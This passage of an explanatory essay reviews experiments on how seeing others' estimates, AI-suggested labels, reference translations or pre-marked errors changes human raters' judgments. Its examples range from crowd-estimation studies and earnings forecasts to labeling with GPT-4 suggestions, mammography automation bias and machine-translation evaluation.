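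When students could see other answers, their estimates varied much less, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true answer was also closer to the edge of the group's range, so someone looking at the 12 answers would have been more likely to search in the wrong place. The students became more confident, even though the group's estimates had hardly improved.

A piece of algebra explains what the loss of diversity does. For any set of estimates,

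squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates.

Suppose the right score is 10 and two raters give 6 and 12. Their average is 9, which has a squared error of 1. Their individual squared errors are 16 and 4, which average 10, and the variance of their scores is 9. After seeing each other's scores, they move to 8 and 10. The average individual squared error drops from 10 to 2 and the variance from 9 to 1, but the average score is still 9 and its squared error is still 1. So if diversity falls and the group's error stays the same, the individuals must have become more accurate on average. This also happened in Zurich, so the exchange helped someone who uses a single student's answer, although the paper's title suggests only damage.

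In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) asked people for numerical estimates, such as the calories in a meal, and randomly assigned them to one of three conditions that differed in whose answers they could see. In decentralized groups of 40, everyone saw the average answer of four others, so everyone had equal influence. In centralized groups, everyone saw one central person's answer. Control groups saw no one else's answers. Seeing others' answers reliably improved the estimates of the decentralized groups and undermined those of the centralized ones. In the decentralized groups, people who were further off revised more, so the average moved towards those who were closer to the truth. This resembles the mechanism Dalkey had described with holdouts and swingers. A central person overrides it because the group moves towards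 that person's answer, even if that person is wrong.

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. Centralization cannot fully explain why the two studies disagree, though, because nobody in the Zurich groups had a privileged position either. They disagree partly because Lorenz and colleagues stressed diversity, range and confidence, while Becker and colleagues stressed the accuracy of the group's estimate. The Zurich groups did not become less accurate, and a footnote in the Lorenz paper mentions a slight improvement, mostly when students saw the average.

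The footnote also explains this improvement. When students were asked for Switzerland's population density, which is 184 people per square kilometer, most guessed too low, but a few guessed so high that the average of the first answers was 2,644. The geometric mean, which dampens such outliers, was 132. Students who saw the average therefore moved up toward a number that was far too high and ended nearer the truth by accident. This looks much like the upward drift in the RAND almanac questions. An average of this sort also gives the most influence to whoever enters the largest number, so a network can have a central figure even when everyone in it is formally equal. A few students did enter absurd values to see how much the mean would move.

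In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants to find out why results in this field conflict. They concluded that network structure matters only in combination with how the first estimates are distributed. A pull towards the mean can help if most people start too low and a few start far too high, but not if the first estimates already center on the truth.

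### Hiding earlier forecasts

These experiments last about an hour and use trivia. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) studied people who forecast for months or years on Estimize, a website that collects predictions of companies' earnings per share. About a third of its users were financial analysts, and the rest included students and people from other industries. Before entering a forecast, users could open a page that showed the current average and everyone's individual forecasts.

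The site logged which users had opened the page showing other people's forecasts. For 2,127 earnings announcements, Da and Huang averaged the forecasts of users who had seen the page and those who had not as two separate groups. Users who had seen it were individually more accurate in 54% of the comparisons, but their forecasts were less diverse, and the average forecast of those who had not seen it was more accurate 59% of the time.

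Users who look may differ from users who don't, so Da and Huang persuaded the site to run an experiment in 2015. For randomly chosen companies, the site hid the page from randomly chosen users until they had entered a forecast. Da and Huang matched each of these blind forecasts with one that another user had made within 24 hours of it with the page in view. This gave them 103 announcements, each with at least 15 such pairs. Individually, the blind forecasts were slightly less accurate, by about a fifth of a cent per share, but their average was more accurate in 62 of the 103 cases.

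This matches the 16-rater example, in which each rating improves but the average gets worse. The evidence is a little weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a p-value below 0.0001, but by a simple sign test, a result of 62 or more out of 103 would occur by chance about one time in forty. The blind users could also still see the average forecast of Wall Street analysts, so the experiment tested hiding other participants' answers while leaving an outside reference in place.

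A smaller comparison is closer to what a rating project might do. As soon as a blind user had entered a forecast, the site revealed the hidden page and allowed a revision. In the 13 cases of the pilot experiment, the average of the blind forecasts significantly beat the average of the revised ones ten times, lost twice and tied once. But the revisions made individual forecasts more accurate for most of the companies. A project that stores only the final answers therefore loses the blind ones, which were usually better for averaging.

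Estimize switched to blind forecasting in November 2015. Over the following year, its average forecasts improved relative to Wall Street's, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

Da and Huang also identified influential users by how often others viewed them, much as a search engine ranks web pages by links. These users were no more accurate than the rest, but others still followed them and gave less weight to their own knowledge. When influential users were optimistic about a company whose share price was falling, the final average got worse. This fits what Becker and colleagues saw in centralized groups.

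### Reviewers who write their own review first

Judging a scientific paper resembles rating an AI output much more than guessing a population density does. Reviewers read a text, weigh several qualities and give a score, and usually nobody can look up the correct score. Two randomized trials have tested whether reviewers at computer science conferences cling to what they see first.

Ivan Stelmakh and colleagues ran a trial at the 2020 edition of ICML, a large machine learning conference where reviewers write their reviews independently and then discuss the paper. For about 1,500 papers, the researchers tried to have either the most positive or the most negative reviewer open the discussion, choosing between the two at random. If the other reviewers had followed the first speaker, papers with a positive opening would have been accepted more often, but the researchers detected no difference.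 Who spoke first may not have mattered because all the reviewers had already committed to an opinion in writing. The trial did not test whether reviewers moved towards one another in general.

Committing early could have a drawback if people then stick to their first score. Ryan Liu and colleagues tested this with 108 researchers. Some reviewed a flawed version of a paper, then learned of the flaw, saw the corrected version and could change their scores. The others saw only the corrected version. The flaw lowered the first scores, but the revised scores were about the same as those of people who had never seen it, so the researchers found no sign that reviewers anchor on their own first judgment. With 108 people, they could have missed a small effect. A colleague's differing opinion might also move a reviewer less than a factual correction does.

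The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) builds on the same order of events. Each expert first studies the question and records a private estimate, usually the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies in that range. The group then sees all the estimates without names and discusses why they differ, with a facilitator who encourages counterarguments. Each expert then gives a new private estimate, and the coordinator averages these. IDEA differs from classic Delphi mainly in letting experts talk to each other, and from an ordinary meeting in not requiring them to agree.

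In 2018 Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol with 76 people in eight groups, who estimated 14 future quantities concerning the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' pooled estimates almost always beat individual ones, and the second round improved both. The discussion also cleared up ambiguous wording that had led people to interpret the same question differently.

Hannah Fraser and colleagues adapted the procedure to a task even closer to rating. Their participants read a claim from a published social science paper and estimated the probability that it would hold up if someone repeated the study. In a validation test with known outcomes, the groups classified 84% of the claims correctly. Structured groups can therefore judge texts well, but it's unclear how much the discussion helped, since averaging the estimates people made before seeing each other's answers might have done nearly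 as well.

### From numbers to verdicts

Many ratings are verdicts, such as "accurate" or "inaccurate", rather than numbers, and conformity affects them differently. Suppose five of nine raters call a sentence accurate and four call it inaccurate. If all nine then see the tally and the four switch to the majority's verdict, the vote becomes nine to nothing but the outcome is the same. When raters move only towards the majority, a second round cannot correct any majority verdict, and it removes the sign that the case was close. A wrong majority verdict can change only if the minority persuades some of the majority, which requires reasons or evidence.

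Suppose that four of five raters pass the Suez sentence, and that the fifth has found out that the canal reopened in 1975. A tally of four to one would put pressure on the only rater who is right, whereas seeing the date would let the others correct themselves. Of the RAND findings, the value of an added fact probably carries over best to rating, because raters often notice different things in the same text. The students at RAND could not look anything up, but raters with a search box can. What they learn from colleagues could lead them to check a detail or persuade them that checking is unnecessary, and these experiments do not show which is more common.

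The upward drifts, however, should mostly disappear. They arose where a guess could be a thousand times too high, which is impossible on a 20-point scale. This removes an accidental benefit of feedback, but also the danger that one absurd answer shifts everyone else's.

Becker and colleagues' favorable finding about decentralized groups applies when raters see a few of one another's ratings, but not when every rater sees a lead rater's verdict. An AI judge visible to all raters is in the same position as the lead rater, since everyone sees its judgment and it receives none of theirs. Whether showing that judgment helps depends on how accurate the judge is and how many ratings the developer will average.

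Many rating tasks also lack a known answer, and whether convergence is useful then depends on the purpose of the ratings. If raters are extending the designers' judgment, the first of Coyne's roles, a disagreement may mean that someone has misread the guidelines, and a discussion like the one in the reef study can clear it up. When raters stand in for the public, their disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure, and some of it is lost whenever they move towards the median. Dalkey mentions some evidence that people barely converge when reporting their personal feelings about a question. If raters do converge on such a question after seeing a tally, the developer has reason to suspect that they have stopped reporting their own views.

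A second round takes time, and not every item needs one. Dalkey found that when a group's first median was already very accurate, changes tended to make it worse. Nobody knows in advance which medians are that accurate, but a wider spread in the first answers suggests a larger error. In Dalkey and Brown's forecasts, the correlation between a group's spread and its error was 0.63, and for almanac questions it was 0.39. A project could therefore keep the first ratings where blind raters agree and ask for a second look, with reasons attached, where they disagree. It has to measure that disagreement before any rater sees a colleague's answer.

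## AI labels shown to annotators before they decide

While the reference in Delphi panels and forecasting groups comes from other people, in many labeling projects it comes from an AI system. In this procedure, called pre-annotation, the system labels every text or image first, and human annotators then confirm or correct its labels. Most research on pre-annotation uses material that no AI produced, such as conversations or medical scans, but an annotator who checks a suggested label does much the same work as a rater who sees an AI judge's verdict.

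### Anchors with and without information

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic anchoring experiment in 1974. Participants watched a wheel numbered 0 to 100, which the experimenters had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and estimated the percentage. The group that saw 10 estimated 25%, and the group that saw 65 estimated 45%. Psychologists often measure this effect with an anchoring index, the difference between the two groups' estimates divided by the difference between the anchors. Here it is 20/55, or 36%.

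Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects to the habit of calling it a bias when people follow an AI system and turn out to be wrong, because an AI label is usually more accurate than a guess and ignoring it would waste useful information. In the classic anchoring experiment, by contrast, the spin of a wheel contained no information about the United Nations, so people should have ignored it.

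Collins's main example is a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The experimenters told the workers that an AI model was right 85% of the time and chose practice examples to match. In the test, they reversed eight of the model's 36 predictions, leaving it 58% accurate. They treated agreement with the reversed predictions as a sign of anchoring bias.

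Suppose a worker who is right 60% of the time without help expects a student to fail, but the model predicts a pass. Assume also that passes and failures are equally common and that the worker and the model make independent errors. If the model is right 85% of the time, it is right in 79% of such disagreements, so the worker should accept its prediction. If it is right only 58% of the time, it is right in 48% of them, and the worker should not. The workers who accepted the model's prediction may therefore have reasoned well from a false statement about its accuracy.

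In a second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, workers who saw the model's predictions did worse than unaided workers when the model was wrong, better when it was right, and about equally well overall. Collins thinks people more often give AI advice too little weight than too much, and cites a review of 106 experiments in which people with AI help usually did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Too little trust in the AI could explain that result, but so could trusting it in the wrong cases.

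Agreement with an AI label doesn't show that the label had any influence, because the annotator might have given the same answer without it. Better evidence comes from cases where the label is wrong or an experimenter has altered it. If people's answers follow the alteration, the label caused those answers. Whether people relied on the label too much depends on how accurate it usually is and what they knew about its accuracy.

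Researchers have tested this with COMPAS, a program that many US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. In a first experiment, 225 online workers read profiles of 40 real defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend. Workers who saw only the profiles were right 54.2% of the time, and those who also saw the COMPAS scores were right 51.0% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. COMPAS alone was right 65.0% of the time. A written warning that the scores might be unfair to minorities made no significant difference either.

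In the second experiment, the researchers lowered the scores shown to one group by three points and raised those shown to another by three points, as far as the scale up to 10 allowed. Participants' own risk scores for the same 40 defendants averaged 3.88 in the group shown lowered scores and 5.96 in the group shown raised scores. The average anchoring index was 57%.

The displayed scores clearly influenced the participants' own. But the participants could not have known that the scores had been altered, and the real program predicts better than they do, so giving the displayed scores more than half the weight might have been reasonable. The first experiment suggests that participants benefited little from a useful reference, perhaps because a person can raise a risk score by two points without changing their answer to the yes-or-no question.

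When annotators follow an AI system's labels, their own labels contain its errors, whether or not we call this bias. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If annotators follow a label because they were told it is more accurate than it is, giving them the correct figure will help more than warning them about anchoring.

### Themes suggested by GPT-4

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested AI labels on a task with no single right answer. They report 350 crowdworkers and 7,000 annotations in the published version, but 410 crowdworkers in the preprint, which gives the detailed results.

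The main material was 200 passages from group conversations in New York about vaccination and local support during the COVID-19 pandemic. Community workers had listed 20 themes, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", and the annotators marked every theme they found in a passage. Five people annotated each passage under each condition, and each person worked under only one condition.

A control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw the themes that OpenAI's GPT-4 had assigned to the passage. One group saw them in a line of text headed "Suggested tags", another saw them under a heading that also identified them as coming from AI, and the third saw a form with the suggested themes already highlighted. The researchers also repeated the plain-text version with another model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and with a second dataset, which had 200 passages from conversations in Boston and a list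 of 41 themes.

The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels for the New York passages that the annotators also gave. The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions.

| Annotators who gave the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not stop the suggestions from influencing them. Highlighting produced the most unanimous labels, probably because accepting a highlighted theme takes no effort. Llama's suggestions had a weaker effect, and majorities of annotators confirmed 65% of them.

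The suggestions did not save time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on a New York passage without help and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, although the assisted groups also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. The assisted groups reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. They don't seem to have clicked through without reading, since they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the control group.

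The suggestions also changed what the labels implied about the people in the conversations. Without help, majorities of annotators found the theme "Basing decisions on data" in only 4 passages, making it one of the rarest. With GPT-4's suggestions in plain text, they found it in 19, as often as "Getting back to normal". The labels made with suggestions might have led a health department to publish more statistics, which the unaided labels would have given it little reason to do.

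### Scoring a model against labels it suggested

Researchers often score a labeling model with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's labels that the ground truth confirms. Recall is the share of the labels in the ground truth that the model also gave. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is 1 if the model's labels match the ground truth exactly, and it is low if either precision or recall is low.

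Suppose GPT-4 assigns a theme to 20 passages, and unaided annotators find it in 4 of those and nowhere else. Precision is 4/20 = 0.20, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.33. Other annotators see GPT-4's labels and accept 15 of the 20. Precision is now 0.75, recall is still 1, and F1 is 0.86. GPT-4's labels are the same in both cases, so its score rises only because its suggestions changed the labels that count as correct.

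Across the New York themes, GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Anyone who saw only the higher scores would have thought the models were nearly ready to replace the annotators.

Some of the increase may come from better labels. A person who checks a passage against 20 themes will overlook a few, and a suggestion that reminds them of one improves the label. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels to check how often this happened. For the theme about life after the pandemic, F1 between GPT-4 and the annotators was already 0.81 without suggestions and stayed there with them, but for "Health Education & Support" it rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Oversights alone are unlikely to explain a starting value as low as 0.20. GPT-4 and the annotators probably interpreted the theme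 differently, and the assisted annotators adopted GPT-4's interpretation.

A study with two AI systems can separate influence from helpful reminders more cleanly. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) used two parsers, Turbo and RBG, which are programs that identify the grammatical structure of sentences. Five students with months of experience labeled 360 sentences by learners of English, giving each word's part of speech, the word it depends on and the relation between the two. For every sentence, one student started from scratch, a second reviewed the result, a third corrected Turbo's output and a fourth corrected RBG's. The students did not know where the labels they were correcting came from. Each line contained a sign that they had to delete to approve the label or follow with a correction.

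This produced three sets of labels, any of which could serve as ground truth. The table gives the percentage of words for which each parser got both the dependency and the relation right.

| Labels treated as correct | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Written and reviewed by people | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected output of Turbo | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Corrected output of RBG | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers score equally well against labels that people wrote from scratch. Against labels that students made by correcting a parser's output, the parser that produced the draft scores about four points higher than the other, so a developer using those labels to choose between the parsers would have picked that one. If a draft only helped the students avoid slips, both parsers should have gained about equally from either draft. Each parser also scored slightly higher against corrections of the other's output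 than against labels written from scratch, which could mean either that the students avoided slips or that they missed errors the parsers shared.

The fifth student compared the three sets without knowing their origin. Where the sets differed, this judge preferred the label people had written in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. The figure was 74% to 85% where a student had approved a label that only one of the parsers gave, but only 52% to 58% where both parsers had given the approved label. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people review the labels on which several parsers agree and write the others from scratch.

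The comparison put the drafts at a slight disadvantage, since two people had worked on each human-made set of labels and only one on each corrected draft. An earlier experiment, from the Penn Treebank project of 1993, found that correcting a program's part-of-speech labels was faster than starting from scratch and gave better labels, but no second person reviewed the labels made from scratch. For a project with a fixed budget, the draft may still be worth using for training data, as long as nobody uses the corrected labels to evaluate the program that wrote it. The proposal to trust shared labels also requires some care with today's AI judges, because Kohli found that even when they were unanimous, they were wrong far more often than independent judges would be.

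### Effort, bonuses and attitudes to AI

One explanation for these results is that accepting a label is less work than replacing it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online participants. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports. Every table came with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and participants said whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures and planted errors in some of them.

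Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They let more errors through than the other participants but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the participants' characteristics. Extra work therefore makes annotators more reluctant to disagree with the AI, whether or not the AI is right.

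Some participants heard that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75, and this had no effect. The bonus was small and hard to win, but a larger or easier one might not have helped either. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions, and a bonus doesn't help someone apply a rule they don't know. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong also made no difference. A participant who overlooked those early errors would have had no reason to become more careful.

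About 1,200 participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those skeptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues note that AI researchers probably like AI more than most people do and may therefore miss errors when they check their own systems.

Hiring only skeptics on this evidence would be a mistake. Four of the seven figures that counted toward the results were wrong, and skepticism improves accuracy when errors are that common. Suppose a skeptic rejects 70% of wrong labels and accepts 65% of correct ones, while a more trusting annotator rejects 60% and accepts 75%. If four labels in seven are wrong, the skeptic is right 68% of the time and the other annotator 66%. If only one label in twenty is wrong, the skeptic is right 65% of the time and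 the other annotator 74%, though the skeptic still catches more of the errors.

All participants saw AI labels, so the experiment can't show how many errors they would have made without the labels. It does show that people who check AI labels don't reliably catch errors that take some knowledge to recognize.

### Whether experts resist

Crowdworkers may follow labels because they know too little to disagree. Radiologists have years of training, and a scan usually has a right answer that researchers can check. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the categories of a standard scale. They believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

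| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave a wrong answer in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. They had been in the profession for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's article *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

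These numbers may overstate the effect of the wrong suggestions. All the radiologists saw suggestions for all the mammograms, so the experiment does not show how often they would have been wrong about the same 12 without help, and some of these may have been difficult. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions that the figures do not apply directly to practice because the AI system was simulated. The radiologists also did not simply copy the suggestions, which were right for 70% of the 40 test mammograms. The inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time and the very experienced ones about 71%, so the inexperienced group would have done better by accepting every suggestion. They followed too many wrong suggestions but also rejected some correct ones.

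AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a more recent experiment that did compare readers' performance with and without AI. Yan Chen and colleagues had ten readers examine 60 cases without help and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the tool missed a cancer, the readers showed over-reliance in the strict sense, as their median detection rate was 71% without the tool and 39% with it.

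Oddly, the readers also improved in the 14 cases where the tool raised a false alarm, correctly clearing 21% without help and 39% with it. Perhaps they had become less inclined to suspect cancer in general by the second reading, which would produce both results. If so, the missing marks explain only part of the fall from 71% to 39%. The readers still examined the missed cancers almost as closely, looking at them for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56, according to eye-tracking.

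Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025). Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans with and without AI help. Without help, the three least experienced readers confidently dismissed 63% of the spots that the AI wrongly marked as aneurysms. When they saw the marks, they dismissed only 23%. The three most experienced readers dismissed 63% both times.

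The least experienced readers also gained the most. With AI help, they found all the aneurysms instead of 69%, while the experts found nearly all of them without it. The exact percentages are unreliable with three readers in each group, but the pattern makes sense because a reference helps or harms people less when they can judge an item well by themselves.

Two of the radiologists gave a reason other than anchoring for following the AI. They said they would feel obliged to order further examinations after an AI finding, even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk. A rater who has to justify every disagreement with the AI judge to an employer is in a similar position. The recorded rating is then no longer the rater's opinion, and a project would have to change the rules to learn what that opinion is.

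Expertise helps less when a task has no single correct answer. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign topics to interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labeled one interview without help and another with GPT-4's labels on the screen. GPT-4's precision was 44.0% against the unaided labels and 71.4% against the assisted ones, and its recall rose from 57.7% to 79.5%. Its F1 score therefore rose from about 0.50 to about 0.75, much like the change among crowdworkers in the New York experiment.

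The experts worked more than twice as fast with the labels, at 225 words per minute instead of 96, but the crowdworkers saved no time. The experts were reading hour-long interviews, and labels probably save more time on a long text than on a passage of a few sentences.

The four experts had also drawn up the list of topics beforehand, two of them after seeing GPT-4's list and two without it. The pair without it came up with 27 topics, and the other pair came up with 12, most of them from GPT-4's list. After discussion, all four agreed on 20 topics, including five that GPT-4's list lacked, such as policing and surveillance. If all four had seen the list first, some of these five might never have come up.

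### When more agreement is a gain

Annotators should agree on what a company emitted in 2020, because the table they are reading contains one correct figure. If one of them reads the wrong column and corrects the mistake after seeing an AI label, agreement and accuracy rise together. But when annotators rate how worried a commenter is who writes "Rents have doubled here, but at least people still want to live here", one may say "very" and another "slightly" without either being mistaken.

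*Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, by Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, surveys research that treats differences between annotators' labels as information. On this view, a dataset should preserve the individual labels instead of reducing them to one, so that a model can learn how different people see a text. Showing annotators an AI label before they decide works against this because it can draw them toward the same answer.

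In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026), annotators labeled social media comments about the housing market in two rounds, first without help and then by editing a language model's labels. They agreed much more often in the second round, and some labels became more or less common. The model's own labels showed no similar shift, which suggests that the comments in the two rounds were not very different. The annotators had more practice by the second round, which can also raise agreement but is less likely to change their choice of labels so markedly.

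When annotators have all seen the same suggestions, higher agreement is an improvement only if the AI system applies the categories more accurately than they do. Higher agreement can also hide difficult passages, because a project that sends only disputed passages to a second round will send fewer of the difficult ones.

A rise in agreement between annotators is better evidence of quality when they have no shared reference. In a separate experiment, Berzak and colleagues had two students label the same newspaper sentences from scratch, then had two other students each review one version. The two versions matched on 88.3% of words before the reviews and 90.3% afterwards. The reviewers shared no AI draft that could have biased them toward the same labels, so the increase most likely came from correcting mistakes.

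A project can look for legitimate disagreement by asking annotators to relabel some passages after a few weeks, without seeing any AI label or their earlier answers. If two annotators disagreed because one overlooked a word, the difference will often disappear. If each gives the same answer as before, they probably read the passage differently, and seeing an AI label first would have hidden that.

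Pre-annotation can also make labels more varied. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025) compared annotation with and without AI suggestions for FrameNet, a catalog of the situations that words bring to mind, such as buying or traveling. Annotators who saw suggestions used a wider variety of these situations than those who worked alone. When a catalog is too large for anyone to remember, a suggestion can show annotators an option they would not have considered. The New York annotators, by contrast, had only 20 themes to choose from, all already listed on the form.

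The harm from lost disagreement also depends on how the labels are used. If developers train the next model on them, it learns partly from an earlier model's suggestions and can pick up errors that annotators didn't correct. For example, if an AI system finds "Basing decisions on data" in too many conversations, its successor would do the same, even though the developer's records would show that five people had checked every label.

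## Reference answers and pre-marked errors in rating translations

In those experiments, annotators saw the AI's answer to the same question they had to answer. People who rate machine translations often see less. They may see a correct translation to compare with the output, or highlights on the words that an AI system has marked as wrong, but they still have to decide how good the translation is.

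In the first set-up, the rater sees the machine translation next to a professional reference translation, usually without the original text, and rates how much of the reference's meaning the machine translation expresses. Someone rating Chinese-to-English translations therefore doesn't need to know Chinese, so a project can draw on far more people.

The second set-up builds on error span annotation (ESA). The rater reads the original and the translation, highlights each error, marks it as minor or major, and then scores the translation from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, an AI judge called a quality estimator first highlights the errors it finds, without using a reference translation. The rater then corrects the highlights and gives the score.

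### Whether the choice of reference changes the score

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, argued that raters favor outputs that happen to resemble the reference they are shown. They used Chinese news sentences that four teams of professionals had each translated into English. Twenty native English speakers rated the same 100 machine translations from 1 (none of the meaning) to 5 (all of it), with five raters using each team's translations as the reference. Another five, who knew Chinese, saw the original sentences instead.

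One machine translation read "But all this is beyond the control of you." Raters whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control" gave it 3.4 on average. Those who saw "But you can't choose that" gave it 2.8, and the other two groups gave it 2.0. Over all 100 sentences, raters with the same reference agreed slightly more often than raters with different ones, with an average kappa of 0.197 compared with 0.163. The groups' average scores also differed:

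| Reference shown | Average score from raters | BLEU score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 0.165 |
| 2 | 2.34 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 0.168 |
| 4 | 2.74 | 0.106 |

Fomicheva and Specia concluded that a reference translation strongly biases raters. They recommended that raters compare translations with the original instead, unless the text allows very few correct translations.

A year later, Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the same data in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* and disagreed. The claim about agreement rested on confidence intervals that did not overlap. Ma and colleagues found several mistakes in how these intervals were calculated, and the corrected ones do overlap. They also pointed out that raters differ a great deal even when they see the same reference. In one group, the most generous rater's average was 0.97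 points above the strictest rater's, more than the 0.76-point gap between the highest and lowest group averages.

The second objection is weaker than it looks, because an average of five raters' scores varies much less than one rater's scores. Given how much raters within a group differed, chance alone would typically separate the highest and lowest of four group averages by only about 0.3 points. If raters were assigned to groups at random, the references probably affected the scores.

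In the table, the raters who saw reference 4 gave the highest scores, although the outputs shared the fewest word sequences with it. This suggests that raters weren't rewarding resemblance to the reference. Perhaps some teams translated more fully than others, so the machine seemed to have left more out next to the fuller translations.

### A direct test of resemblance

Ma and colleagues also ran their own experiment with the same 100 outputs. Professional translators, who saw only the original and the machine's version, corrected each output. A corrected output differs from the machine's version only where the translator found a fault, so comparing the two shouldn't penalize good but unusual wording. Crowdworkers then scored every output twice, once against an ordinary reference and once against its corrected version. The researchers averaged at least 15 scores per output for each comparison.

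Hardly any outputs scored well against the corrected version and badly against the ordinary reference, as some would have if raters punished unfamiliar wording. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.885, and for 70 translations from English into Spanish it was 0.854. BLEU, which scores outputs by counting matching words, had correlations of only 0.399 and 0.588 with the scores against the corrected versions. The wording of the outputs therefore varied enough to make BLEU unreliable, but it did not seem to mislead the raters.

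Two outputs did not fit the pattern. One had a faulty reference. In the other, the machine translated "A straightforward man" as "un hombre sencillo" (a simple man), while the reference had "un hombre sincero" (a sincere man). Ma and colleagues consider both translations correct and the case rare. But it shows that a reference can make ratings less accurate even when raters are unbiased. The raters correctly saw that the two phrases differ in meaning, and they marked down a correct translation as a result.

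The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they measure different things. Fomicheva and Specia tested whether scores change with the reference. Ma and colleagues used correlation to test whether good outputs stay ahead of bad ones, and correlation can't detect a change that affects all outputs equally. If a reference made every rater take ten points off every output, the correlation would still be perfect. The data from both studies are consistent with a reference making raters stricter or more lenient overall while leaving the order of the outputs mostly intact. This would matter little to a developer comparing two systems using the same references, but quite a lot to one who publishes only translations scoring above 80.

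Neither study provides much evidence about good translations, because on average these outputs conveyed only around half of the meaning. A reference does the most harm when an output is as good as the reference but different from it, and today's systems produce such outputs far more often.

### Errors marked in advance

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) tested the assisted version of error span annotation in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*. They hired 21 professional translators to rate translations from English into German. The highlights came from GEMBA, a quality estimator that prompts OpenAI's GPT-4 to list errors. GEMBA tends to mark too much. The researchers wanted this because deleting a false mark takes less time than searching for a missed error.

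| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Average score (0 to 100) | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two raters' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correlation between a rater's first and repeated scores | 0.22 | 0.49 |

According to the abstract, the marks cut the time per error from 71 seconds to 31. Most of that drop comes from the larger number of errors, many of which raters only had to leave in place. The time per segment, which determines what a project costs, fell by only about 10%.

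Raters kept most of the marks. When GEMBA had marked a single error in a segment, they deleted it 28% of the time, though some of these deletions only moved the highlight to neighboring words. When GEMBA had marked nothing, they added nothing 88% of the time. Zouhar and colleagues take this as confirmation that GEMBA misses little. But the raters had seen that GEMBA found no errors, and they may have assumed the unmarked segments were correct. Scores that raters gave without seeing the marks would test this better.

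The higher agreement is also hard to interpret, because both raters saw the same highlights just before choosing a score, as did a rater who repeated the task. Zouhar and colleagues argue that automation bias cannot explain the more consistent scores, since people alone assign them, but the highlights could still have influenced those people. Better evidence comes from an earlier expert annotation of the same translations, made without GEMBA's marks. The assisted scores correlated more strongly with it than the unassisted ones did, so the marks probably did make the ratings more accurate.

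### The check for over-reliance

Zouhar and colleagues looked for over-reliance in two ways. They first counted how many marks the raters changed over the course of the task. Raters who had come to trust GEMBA too much would have changed fewer as they went on, but the number did not decline.

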